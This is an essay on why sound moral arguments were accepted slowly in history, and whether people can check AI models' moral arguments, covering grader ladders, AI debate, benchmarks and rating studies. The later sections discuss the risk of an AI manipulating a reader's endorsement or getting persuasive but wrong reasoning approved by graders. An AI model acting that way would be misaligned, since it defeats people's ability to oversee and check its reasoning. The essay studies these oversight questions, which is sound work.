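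Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792) reached a second edition within the year. Wollstonecraft argued that virtue depends on reason and that reason develops only with use. Girls taught only to please men would grow up frivolous, and people would then cite their frivolity as proof that education would be wasted on them. She wanted girls to have the same schooling as boys. In 1798 her widower, William Godwin, published a memoir that revealed her love affairs, and many people dismissed the book because of the scandal, though it had no bearing on the argument.

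John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that nobody could know what women were naturally capable of, because everyone had observed them only under men's control. He added that there was no need to forbid women to do what they naturally couldn't do. Britain gave women the vote on the same terms as men in 1928.

Opponents of women's equality relied on the factual premise that women were less able to reason, which was hard to test while universities excluded women. In 1890, Philippa Fawcett provided some evidence against it by scoring higher than every man in Cambridge's final mathematics examinations. Cambridge did not give women full degrees until 1948.

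### Beccaria's two conclusions

The Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria attacked both torture and the death penalty in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), a short book that was read across Europe within about two years. His main argument against torture was that if a suspect's guilt is certain, the court doesn't need a confession, and if it is uncertain, the court may be tormenting an innocent person. He also argued that torture tests endurance, so criminals strong enough to withstand it are acquitted while weaker innocent people are convicted.

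Cesare Beccaria made three arguments against the death penalty: nobody would have agreed to give the state the power to kill them, the lasting example of a life in prison deters people better than a brief execution, and it is absurd for the state to commit murder to discourage it.

Austria abolished judicial torture in 1776, Tuscany in 1786 and France by 1788. Tuscany also abolished the death penalty in 1786 but brought it back four years later. Britain abolished it permanently for murder in 1969 and France in 1981, while the United States, Japan and China still execute people. The arguments against torture and the death penalty came from the same author in the same book, so fame can't explain why torture was abolished sooner and more widely. The reason may be that the dilemma about torture relies mostly on courts' existing claim that they wanted to convict the guilty and spare the innocent.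 The case against the death penalty depends on a disputed theory of the state and a claim about deterrence that is still hard to test.

But the argument against torture was much older than Beccaria. In *The City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine observed that judges torture people to find out whether they are innocent, and so make them suffer for crimes they may not have committed. He concluded that a wise judge would regret this but do it anyway. In *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977), the historian John Langbein argued that torture declined mainly because the rules of evidence changed. Courts had needed a confession or two eyewitnesses to convict someone of a serious crime. Once judges could impose lesser punishments on weaker evidence, they no longer had to extract confessions. On this account, courts were already coming to need torture less when Beccaria argued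 against it.

### Four explanations for the delay

The table splits each delay into two parts. The dates when an argument became widely known are approximate, and changes in the law are only a proxy for changes of mind.

| Conclusion | From first argument to wide publicity | From publicity to acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery is wrong (Britain) | About 1,400 years (380–1787) | 46 years (1833) |
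| Slavery is wrong (Pennsylvania Quakers) | 50 years (1688–1738) | 38 years (1776) |
| Sex between men should be legal (England) | About 170 years (1785–1957) | 10 years (1967) |
| Women should have equal rights (Britain, the vote) | None (1792) | 136 years (1928) |
| Courts should not use torture (Austria, Tuscany, France) | 2 years (1764–1766) | 10 to 22 years (1776–1788) |
| The state should not execute murderers (Britain) | 2 years (1764–1766) | 203 years (1969) |

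In the longest delays, most of the time passed before the arguments were widely known. Even after that, acceptance took much longer than anyone would need to follow the reasoning.

Some arguments may have taken a long time to be accepted because their premises were hard to verify. This explanation fits the dispute about women's abilities best. It partly fits slavery, since many British people believed falsehoods about Africans until witnesses corrected them. It doesn't fit the Germantown protest, whose readers already accepted the golden rule and condemned theft.

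People also had an interest in rejecting the conclusions. Slave-owning Quakers would have lost property, and men would have lost power over their wives. But interest doesn't explain everything. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises a lecture in which the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson discusses John Newton, a devout Christian who captained slave ships without moral scruples. He left the sea in 1754 but didn't publish his attack on the slave trade until 1788, when the campaign against it was under way. He knew the facts at first hand, and he had not earned his living from the trade for 34 years.

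Anderson argues that power biases people's moral reasoning and that argument alone rarely corrects the bias. Petitions, boycotts and revolts force powerful people to take a claim seriously, and new ways of living then show whether it works in practice. Slave owners had predicted, for instance, that freed people would not work. After emancipation, Jamaica's sugar output fell because many freed people left the plantations to farm for themselves. Planters could call this a failure, but it also showed, as no argument could have, what the workers preferred once they had a choice. People still had to judge whose preferences mattered. Drawing general lessons from one country's history is also risky.

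A third explanation is that many of those who would have agreed had no political voice. Enslaved people knew something was wrong without hearing it from Gregory. No women and few working men could vote for the Parliament that abolished slavery in 1833, and the Parliaments that upheld the sodomy laws heard from few men who would admit to breaking them. If acceptance means agreement among everyone affected, some of these arguments had a lot of it from the start, and the table shows only how long it took to convince the people in charge.

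Finally, people may have changed their minds for reasons other than argument. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah finds that the arguments against duelling, Chinese foot-binding and Atlantic slavery were familiar long before each practice ended, and that each collapsed when people came to see it as dishonourable. Chinese reformers complained that foot-binding made foreigners laugh at their country, and families pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. British workers came to see slavery as an insult to labour, and so to themselves.

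The Germantown Quakers had already appealed to honour in 1688. They warned that Pennsylvania was getting a bad name in Europe, where people heard that Quakers treated men like cattle. Their appeal failed, perhaps because few of the people whose respect Quakers wanted objected to slavery at the time. Shame depends on an audience that already disapproves, so Appiah's theory doesn't explain how the first such audience formed. Argument may have mattered more at that stage.

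In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people tend to extend moral concern to outsiders when they feel safe from violence, disease and scarcity, and to withdraw it when they feel threatened. They also think that people can reason about their moral rules and revise them, but only under favourable conditions. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, similarly links the start of the British campaign to the American Revolution and its aftermath. If they are right, a moral argument may be accepted in one century but not in another, even if it is equally easy to check in both.

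### Accepting an argument and acting on it

In 1773 Patrick Henry, later the first governor of the state of Virginia, wrote to thank a Quaker for a book against slavery. He agreed with it and was amazed that Christians could defend the practice. He admitted that he owned slaves himself because living without them would be inconvenient. He wrote, "I will not, I cannot justify it," but he kept them until he died.

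Henry had no trouble checking the argument, but anyone who looked only at his household would have concluded that he had rejected it or hadn't understood it. Laws and customs can mislead historians in the same way, because a society can keep doing something that many of its members know they can't defend.

A long delay is therefore evidence that an argument is hard to check only if people heard it, honestly tried to assess it and still got it wrong. The Quaker meetings of 1688 declined to assess the argument, and Newton seems never to have asked himself the question. The dispute about women is the most likely of these cases to meet that standard, since some people who thought carefully about women's abilities were misled by what they saw around them. But many opponents of equality had a stake in the answer.

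People's acceptance of a moral argument is stronger evidence for it when they lose something by accepting it. The Quakers who gave up their slaves in the 1770s had good reason to look for a flaw in the argument, so their agreement counts for more than that of a Londoner who owned none. But by then they also faced expulsion if they refused, so their agreement is still not proof.

### Bad arguments that won quickly

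Most educated people in Britain or the United States now accept the arguments in these cases, except the one about the death penalty. Historians look for the first person who opposed slavery because slavery was later abolished. Nobody lists the bad moral arguments from 1688 that convinced no one, so the record makes early dissenters look wiser, and their critics more obtuse, than a fair sample would.

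The record also leaves out arguments that succeeded quickly and turned out to be wrong. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and in 1907 Indiana passed the first law for the compulsory sterilisation of people whom officials considered unfit. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a similar law in Virginia by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued by comparison:

1. The state may ask its best citizens to give up their lives in war.
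2. Sterilisation is a smaller sacrifice, and the people in question already weaken the state.
3. So the state may demand it of them.

In Buck v. Bell (1927), Justice Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. About thirty US states and several European countries passed compulsory sterilisation laws, and many scientists, university teachers and social reformers supported them. American doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people. Virginia repealed its law in 1974.

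The argument from vaccination to sterilisation resembles Singer's comparison of the drowning child with the distant one, and anyone checking it should likewise have asked whether the two cases differ in a relevant way. Vaccination, unlike sterilisation, protects the person who receives it and takes nothing away from them. Officials had also wrongly claimed that Carrie Buck, the woman in the case, was feeble-minded, like her mother and her baby. Buck had become pregnant after being raped, and her daughter later made the honour roll at school. The judges could have learned some of this if Buck's lawyer, who supported sterilisation, had seriously tried to defend her.

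The factors that explain why good arguments were accepted slowly also explain why this one was accepted quickly. Accepting it required nothing of the people who had to be convinced, and those who would have objected were in institutions. Fast acceptance is therefore weak evidence that people checked an argument, just as slow acceptance is weak evidence that they couldn't.

We can reduce the selection problem by looking at everything a person argued for instead of only what succeeded. Lay refused to eat meat because he thought animals were God's creatures, and he smashed tobacco pipes in a meeting to protest against slave labour, luxury and smoking. Most people now accept his view of slavery, but most still eat meat. People will count the persistence of meat-eating as a delay of nearly 300 years only if they think Lay was right about animals.

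### Classroom experiments on eating meat

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can choose the argument before they know how people will respond. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,332 students in four courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article by James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a film that included footage of factory farms. The others did the same with material on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

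Campus restaurants supplied 13,642 receipts from 495 of the students. Meat purchases fell in the first group but not in the second, and showed no sign of rebounding over the following weeks. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the second.

The film might have done the work, or the instructors, since everyone who taught the sessions on meat was a vegetarian. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated the study with mostly non-vegetarian instructors and showed the film to only half the students. These are the shares of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat:

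| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
| 2020, charity ethics | 52% | 52% |
| 2023, meat ethics with film | 51% | 37% |
| 2023, meat ethics without film | 50% | 47% |
| 2023, students not in the courses | 52% | 53% |

The small drop among students not shown the film could be due to chance. Across purchases of all sizes, meat's share fell from 30% to 25% in that group, which was barely statistically significant. The second study had receipts from only 113 of the students who took the class, too few to determine how much the film added. The film made no detectable difference to opinions, though. Among students who answered both questionnaires, the share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Having a vegetarian instructor made no detectable difference to purchases.

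Like Patrick Henry, many students didn't act on what they believed. In the second study, students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical still bought meat in 35% of their larger purchases, compared with 50% for the other students. In the first study, researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and only 10% of those who used them chose a vegetarian meal, whichever class they had taken.

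### Arguments for giving to charity

Schwitzgebel had less success at first with arguments for charity. He writes in Nautilus that he and his colleagues found several times that moving stories about children raised donations but their philosophical arguments didn't. He and Fiery Cushman then offered a prize for an argument that worked. They tested 20 entries and gave the best five to new readers, who could donate part of a possible $10 bonus. Average donations for the five arguments ranged from $3.32 to $3.98, compared with $2.58 among people who had read a passage from a science textbook.

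Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry. They said that $25 can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and asked readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight. Most parents would pay $25,000 or more if they could, and a stranger's child must matter more than a thousandth as much as their own.

The Splintered Mind (2024) describes a larger test of 90 arguments on about 9,000 people. Arguments that mentioned children brought in an average of $3.76, compared with $3.26 for the others. Arguments that answered objections brought in slightly less than those that didn't, $3.29 against $3.45. That difference may well be due to chance, since the researchers compared twenty features, but there is no sign that answering objections helped, even though a careful checker would want those answers.

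These studies show that an argument can change what people do within minutes or days, so the long historical delays were not due to a general inability to respond to moral reasoning. The studies don't show that people responded because the argument was good, since a worse one in the same style might have worked just as well.

Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, came close to testing this. They gave people facts about a charity, with numbers showing either that a donation would do a great deal of good or that it would do hardly any. People donated roughly the same amount in both cases.

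## Whether people can check an AI's moral arguments

People who pay as little attention to the numbers as the donors Vieira and colleagues studied would be easy to mislead, and AI models can write persuasively about almost anything. Researchers who hope AI will help answer moral questions have therefore disagreed about whether people could tell its good arguments from its bad ones.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, wrote in 2022 that even a mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science can recognise an important new idea that they could never have had. He thought philosophy papers were also easier to evaluate than to write, particularly if their writers have to justify their claims convincingly. However, a convincing justification can still be wrong.

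Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI in 2022, wrote that year that philosophy is often much harder to evaluate than technical research. He held that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, but thought this may not always be true of philosophy. He could easily imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that was very hard to refute, but not an equally persuasive false claim about mathematics or data. He also thought that people might need to solve only a few new philosophical problems to prevent the worst risks from AI, and could postpone questions such as which AIs matter morally.

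The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that people will soon hear persuasive arguments for giving AIs legal rights and won't be able to put off answering them. He asked Leike how likely it was that training AI to do philosophy would work, that it would clearly fail, or that it would appear to work while people accepted persuasive but wrong arguments. Dai feared that by the time a failure became clear, AI would match humans at everything except philosophy. If the training only appeared to work, people might never discover that they had been fooled.

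Dai returned to the subject in a 2026 interview with Forethought, which covered whether AIs' wisdom will lag dangerously behind their skill at coding and mathematics, and whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AIs with crucial questions. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Dai had earlier compared philosophy with mathematics before the invention of logic, when someone might have thought that a proof was good only because people found it convincing. Logicians later found rules for checking proofs, and even a computer can apply them. Dai doesn't know whether philosophy has similar standards that nobody has found yet.

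### Why ethics gets so little feedback

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, explained in January 2026 why ethics may be unusually hard to evaluate. Nobody can yet check an AI's forecast for 2040, but people can judge its forecasting skill by grading its forecasts for next month. They have no similar test for ethics, because they can find out which moral views became popular but not whether those views were right.

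There may also be no right answer independent of how humans reflect. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People could extend their existing moral ideas to this case in several ways, and perhaps none is objectively correct. They might still want an AI to extend those ideas the way they would, just as they might want their children to continue a family tradition.

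If Carlsmith is right about this, one part of checking becomes easier, because a person only has to judge whether she would endorse the AI's reasoning after reflection. But her endorsement is a good test only if the AI hasn't manipulated her into giving it. Carlsmith thinks a superintelligent AI would have to apply the concept of manipulation to forms of influence that people can't understand. To check whether it had applied the concept correctly, she would have to answer an ethical question about a form of influence she can't understand.

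He doesn't think people have to solve all this before building advanced AI. Nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives, and societies survive many philosophical mistakes.

### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog builds a plan on the claim that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce:

1. Human philosophers grade AI models on how well they reason, and developers modify the models to score better.
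2. If philosophers can recognise work somewhat above their own level, this produces models that are somewhat better at philosophy than they are.
3. Those models grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The graders are supposed to reward skill, not agreement with their own views. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests running the process with several different models and trusting the answers they converge on. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and that AIs that fell short would probably still get closer than humans.

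He concedes that at some level graders might stop being able to recognise work that is better than their own, but says it would be surprising if they lost this ability abruptly. Even a gradual loss could cause trouble. Suppose each round of grading has a 10% chance of rewarding a persuasive mistake, and later graders never notice it because earlier ones trained them to approve of it. The chance of getting through ten rounds without such a mistake is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

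Graders who reward only skill could also end up with one brilliant Kantian model and one brilliant utilitarian model. Bentham's Bulldog answers that anyone competent enough in biology can see that evolution is true, so enough competence in philosophy may reveal which moral theory is true. But biologists had fossils and living species to study, and specialists in ethics remain divided about the main moral theories. If the models converged on one theory, that would be some evidence for it, but less than it seems, because they would all have learned from much the same human writing and could share its mistakes.

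A commenter on Forethought's website raised a simpler objection. They asked why anybody should believe that people are better at recognising good philosophy than at doing it, since this was not at all obvious. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought's podcast, also doubted that AIs evaluating AIs would work as well as the plan requires.

### Choosing methods on questions with known answers

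Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman may be the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions, another to simplicity, and a third to judgements about particular cases. The developers would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then ask that AI the philosophical questions.

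The plan's great advantage is that people could choose the winner without judging any philosophy. For the same reason, the contest can't distinguish between AIs that differ only in ethics. Two AIs that reason identically about physics and forecasting would get the same score even if one trusts the common reaction to pushing a man off a footbridge and the other discounts it.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning about checkable questions may differ from good reasoning about ethics, and that an AI may also need the right moral intuitions to start from. In reply to a reader, he agreed that developers should add philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. The reader asked how anyone would decide which answers to count as right, which is the problem Cummins raised about calibrating intuitions.

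Dai doubts that the same methods suit both kinds of question. He has worked in cryptography, where people have to be intelligent and careful to last in the field, yet he thinks most cryptographers are not particularly good philosophers. Somebody pointed out that Dai is good at both. Dai's observation is informal, and cryptographers may have spent less time on philosophy, but it is a reason not to assume that skill in cryptography carries over to philosophy.

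### How people rate AI moral advice

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why certain acts were or weren't wrong, without saying that GPT-4 had written some of the explanations. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations above those written by undergraduates. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to GPT-4's style.

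*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of a stronger human adviser, Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder, 900 people judged the advice on 50 dilemmas and rated GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Scientific American quotes the researchers' conclusion that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

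The ratings don't support such a strong conclusion, because nobody knew which advice was right. They show that people thought GPT-4o's advice was more correct, which they might also have thought if it was just more fluent or agreeable. People's judgments also depend on what they know about the author. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* found that people preferred AI advice in 53.7% of dilemmas when they didn't know its source. When they knew the source, they preferred it in 27%, or 47% if they had also seen how good the AI's advice was.

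Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked people to judge separate parts of moral reasoning. In their first experiment, 590 people compared answers that six AI models and members of the public gave to 12 published scenarios. They judged which answer better identified the morally important features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a clear conclusion and noticed missing information. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of these. GPT-4o had the highest score of any model for identifying important features, which corresponds to winning about 58% of direct comparisons.

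The published scenarios contained little except morally important details, so Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new ones that mixed important details with irrelevant ones. Another 586 people judged the answers. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score corresponds to winning about 41% of comparisons. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But they suggest that a scenario with few irrelevant details can hide a model's failure to notice what matters, and that a reader who sees only an AI's tidy argument would miss the same failure.

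The second experiment also included answers by professional philosophers, and the judges rated them no higher than the public's. Philosophers may reason no better about everyday dilemmas, or they may reason better and the judges couldn't tell, which would mean that recognising good moral reasoning takes more skill than Christiano supposed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It may also have understated the philosophers' advantage, because Kilov and colleagues picked the best of three philosophers' answers to each scenario, but the best of about five from the public.

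The judges didn't agree very strongly. On average, 73% of them chose the same answer in a comparison. If eight people chose between two answers at random, the more popular answer would still get about 64% of the votes on average.

Judges with relevant training may notice more. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) describes a test in which 120 members of university debating teams judged debates without knowing who had written them. On a seven-point scale, they gave GPT-5.4 an average of 6.01 for making its values clear, compared with 5.77 for humans. But when they compared a human debate with an AI one on the same topic, they chose the human one as more focused 74% of the time. They evidently noticed weaker organisation even when the prose was clear, though they weren't asked which side was right.

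### Marking the reasoning

Another approach is to give graders a list of things a good answer should contain. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require an answer to mention a particular person's interests or explain a trade-off. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, with negative weights for things an answer should avoid.

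Two experts independently marked the same answers and agreed well on which criteria each answer met, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. Agreement among the human judges in the Counterexample Game was at most 0.38. People seem to agree much more easily on whether an answer discusses a consideration than on whether a counterexample succeeds.

The criteria are designed not to favour either side of a dilemma. To test this, experts wrote strong answers to 30 dilemmas, and other experts wrote strong answers defending the opposite conclusions. The two sets of answers scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This neutrality is fair to people who disagree, but it means a high score can't show that a verdict is correct.

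The benchmark also provides a little evidence about Shulman's plan. Models' scores on the benchmark barely correlated with their scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning. However, longer reasoning had more chances to meet a criterion, so the benchmark scores depended partly on length and may be a poor measure of moral reasoning.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that many of the criteria were too narrow. Under the benchmark's own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the criteria for 500 of the dilemmas against this rule and rewrote 44% of them. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

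That shows how much the scores depend on who writes the criteria. But two of the tested models had also decided which human standards to relax. After the changes, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so either the small model reasons about ethics almost as well or the new criteria don't distinguish between the two. Zhu and Lazar also acknowledge that lists of criteria don't test for logical fallacies, although logic is the part of an argument people can check most reliably.

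Few researchers have tried to fill this gap. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as the view of a group of online workers, and only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None tested whether the reasons a model gave were the real basis for its verdict.

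Snoswell and colleagues recommend breaking moral justification into steps and assessing each one. They hope to train AI verifiers to recognise good moral reasoning, then use the verifiers to train better reasoners. They base this on the principle that generating answers is harder than verifying them, but the standard examples of that principle come from subjects where a rule determines which answers are correct.

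### A model that graded its own arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind tried something like one rung of the ladder by training a small version of Gemma-4 on its own judgements of argument quality. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and compared every pair in both orders. Training then made it more likely to write the kinds of arguments it had preferred.

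The model's preferences were fairly similar to people's. On a separate set of arguments, the untrained model gave the same verdict in both orders for about two thirds of the pairs. Where it did, and people strongly preferred one argument, it chose the same one 93% of the time. Training on these preferences changed the model as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
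| Cases where it sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Correct choices of a fable's moral from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model also used words such as "must" and "should" more often and hedged less. It had learned to sound more confident and to stick to its verdicts, but its judgement had not improved on the researchers' measures. A larger model with better graders might do better, and a fable's moral is a limited test of ethics. Still, the experiment shows how a ladder could go wrong even when its graders mostly prefer the same arguments people do.

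### Debate when the answer is known

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs could argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, so that each would point out the other's errors. Researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether this helps. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

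The debaters could quote the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine, so a judge could confirm some of the evidence without reading the whole story. Debaters on a moral question can quote a medical study in the same way, but no text settles whether a moral premise is true.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that it can be hard to tell good moral reasoning from rhetoric that merely justifies a verdict. It adds that studies of debate on ambiguous moral questions have examined factors such as prior beliefs and how the debaters interact, but not whether the verdicts are justifiable. The evidence so far that debate helps people find the truth comes from other subjects. Debate could still help with the logical and factual parts of a moral argument, because people can usually confirm an error in those parts once an opponent points it out.

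### Nodding along

Schwitzgebel has a different worry about people who approve AI writing. In the Daily Nous piece of July 2026, he says there is a "huge cognitive difference" between nodding along to a text and producing one. Readers can easily let an approximate word pass because they don't have to look for the right one, as writers do. He is concerned with philosophers who put their names to AI drafts, but a reader checking a moral argument can make the same mistake. If an argument uses "harm" in two senses, she may not notice unless she tries to say what the word means in each line.

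One commenter asked Claude to continue a half-written paper and sometimes found its reasoning hard to follow. The commenter was unsure whether those passages made sense, and realised they had always assumed that difficult passages by human authors were worth the effort. Another commenter, the philosopher Patrick Lin, warned that AI lets people produce arguments faster than anybody can answer them.

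A third commenter asked whether an AI's solution to the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, would also not be worth reading. When Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude in November 2026, hardly anyone needed to read it, because computers had checked it. People still have to read an AI's moral argument to check it. A reader can guard against agreeing too easily by putting the argument away and writing it out in her own words, which uses some of the abilities that Hills requires for moral understanding.

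### An argument about pugs

Suppose a woman is about to buy a pug and asks an AI model whether there is anything wrong with that. It gives her this argument:

1. Pug puppies have a high risk of lifelong breathing problems, because people have bred them for flat faces.
2. People who buy pugs from breeders cause more pugs to be born.
3. These people could be just as happy with a breed that doesn't have such problems.
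4. It is wrong to harm animals when one could be just as happy without doing so.
5. So people who buy pugs from breeders do something wrong.

She checks the logic first. Line 4 is about harming animals, but lines 1 to 3 don't include the claim that buyers harm any. Harming a dog normally means making it worse off than it would otherwise have been, and without buyers these pugs would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to name a dog that buyers have made worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

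She can conclude that the argument is invalid as it stands, which doesn't show that line 5 is false. She could discover this without a view about pugs, by paying attention to the word "harm". If she had missed the gap, another person or model could have pointed it out, and she could have confirmed it in a minute.

She asks the model to repair the argument, and it replaces line 4:

- **4\*.** It is wrong to cause animals to be born with a high risk of lifelong breathing problems when one could be just as happy without doing so.

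Line 5 now follows, so she knows that anyone who thinks it is fine to buy pugs from breeders must reject line 1, 2, 3 or 4\*.

Lines 1 to 3 are factual claims. For line 1 she can consult vets and published research, and she should look up any study the model cites, since models sometimes invent references. In 2022 researchers at the Royal Veterinary College in London reported that British pugs were about 54 times as likely as other dogs to have a breathing disorder linked to flat faces. Line 2 depends on how breeders respond to demand. One sale may change nothing, but over time breeders produce roughly as many puppies as people will buy. Line 2 doesn't apply to pugs from a rescue centre, so the conclusion doesn't either.

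Line 3 is partly about her, and she knows more about that than any vet. It is probably true if she has only ever wanted a small, friendly dog, but it may be false if she grew up with pugs and has never taken to another breed. If it is false, the argument doesn't apply to her. If she accepts all three lines, she can conclude that buying a pug would probably help cause dogs to be born with breathing problems, for a pleasure she could get in another way. She would need a further reason to conclude that buying one is wrong.

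That depends on line 4\*, which she has to judge for herself. She can test it on other cases. Suppose a breeder can mate either of two pairs of dogs at the same cost, and chooses the pair whose puppies will struggle to breathe because she likes their colour. Those puppies would not otherwise have existed, yet many people would think the breeder acted wrongly, which supports 4\*. But the woman may also believe that an act can't be wrong if it leaves nobody worse off. If so, she must either give up that belief or decide that the breeder did nothing wrong. Philosophers have argued about this choice since the 1980s, and it can't be settled by calculation.

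If she accepts 4\*, she should accept the conclusion, and she will have checked the argument instead of deferring to the model. If she rejects it, she can say exactly where she disagrees with the model's argument. If she can't decide, she may still have a good reason to choose another breed, because line 3 implies that she would lose little by doing so.

She also can't be sure that the model's argument includes everything that matters. She could ask it, or a different model, for the best argument that buying a pug is fine, and check that one in the same way. If she agrees with whichever argument she read last, her agreement is poor evidence for either, and she should go back to the premises where they differ.
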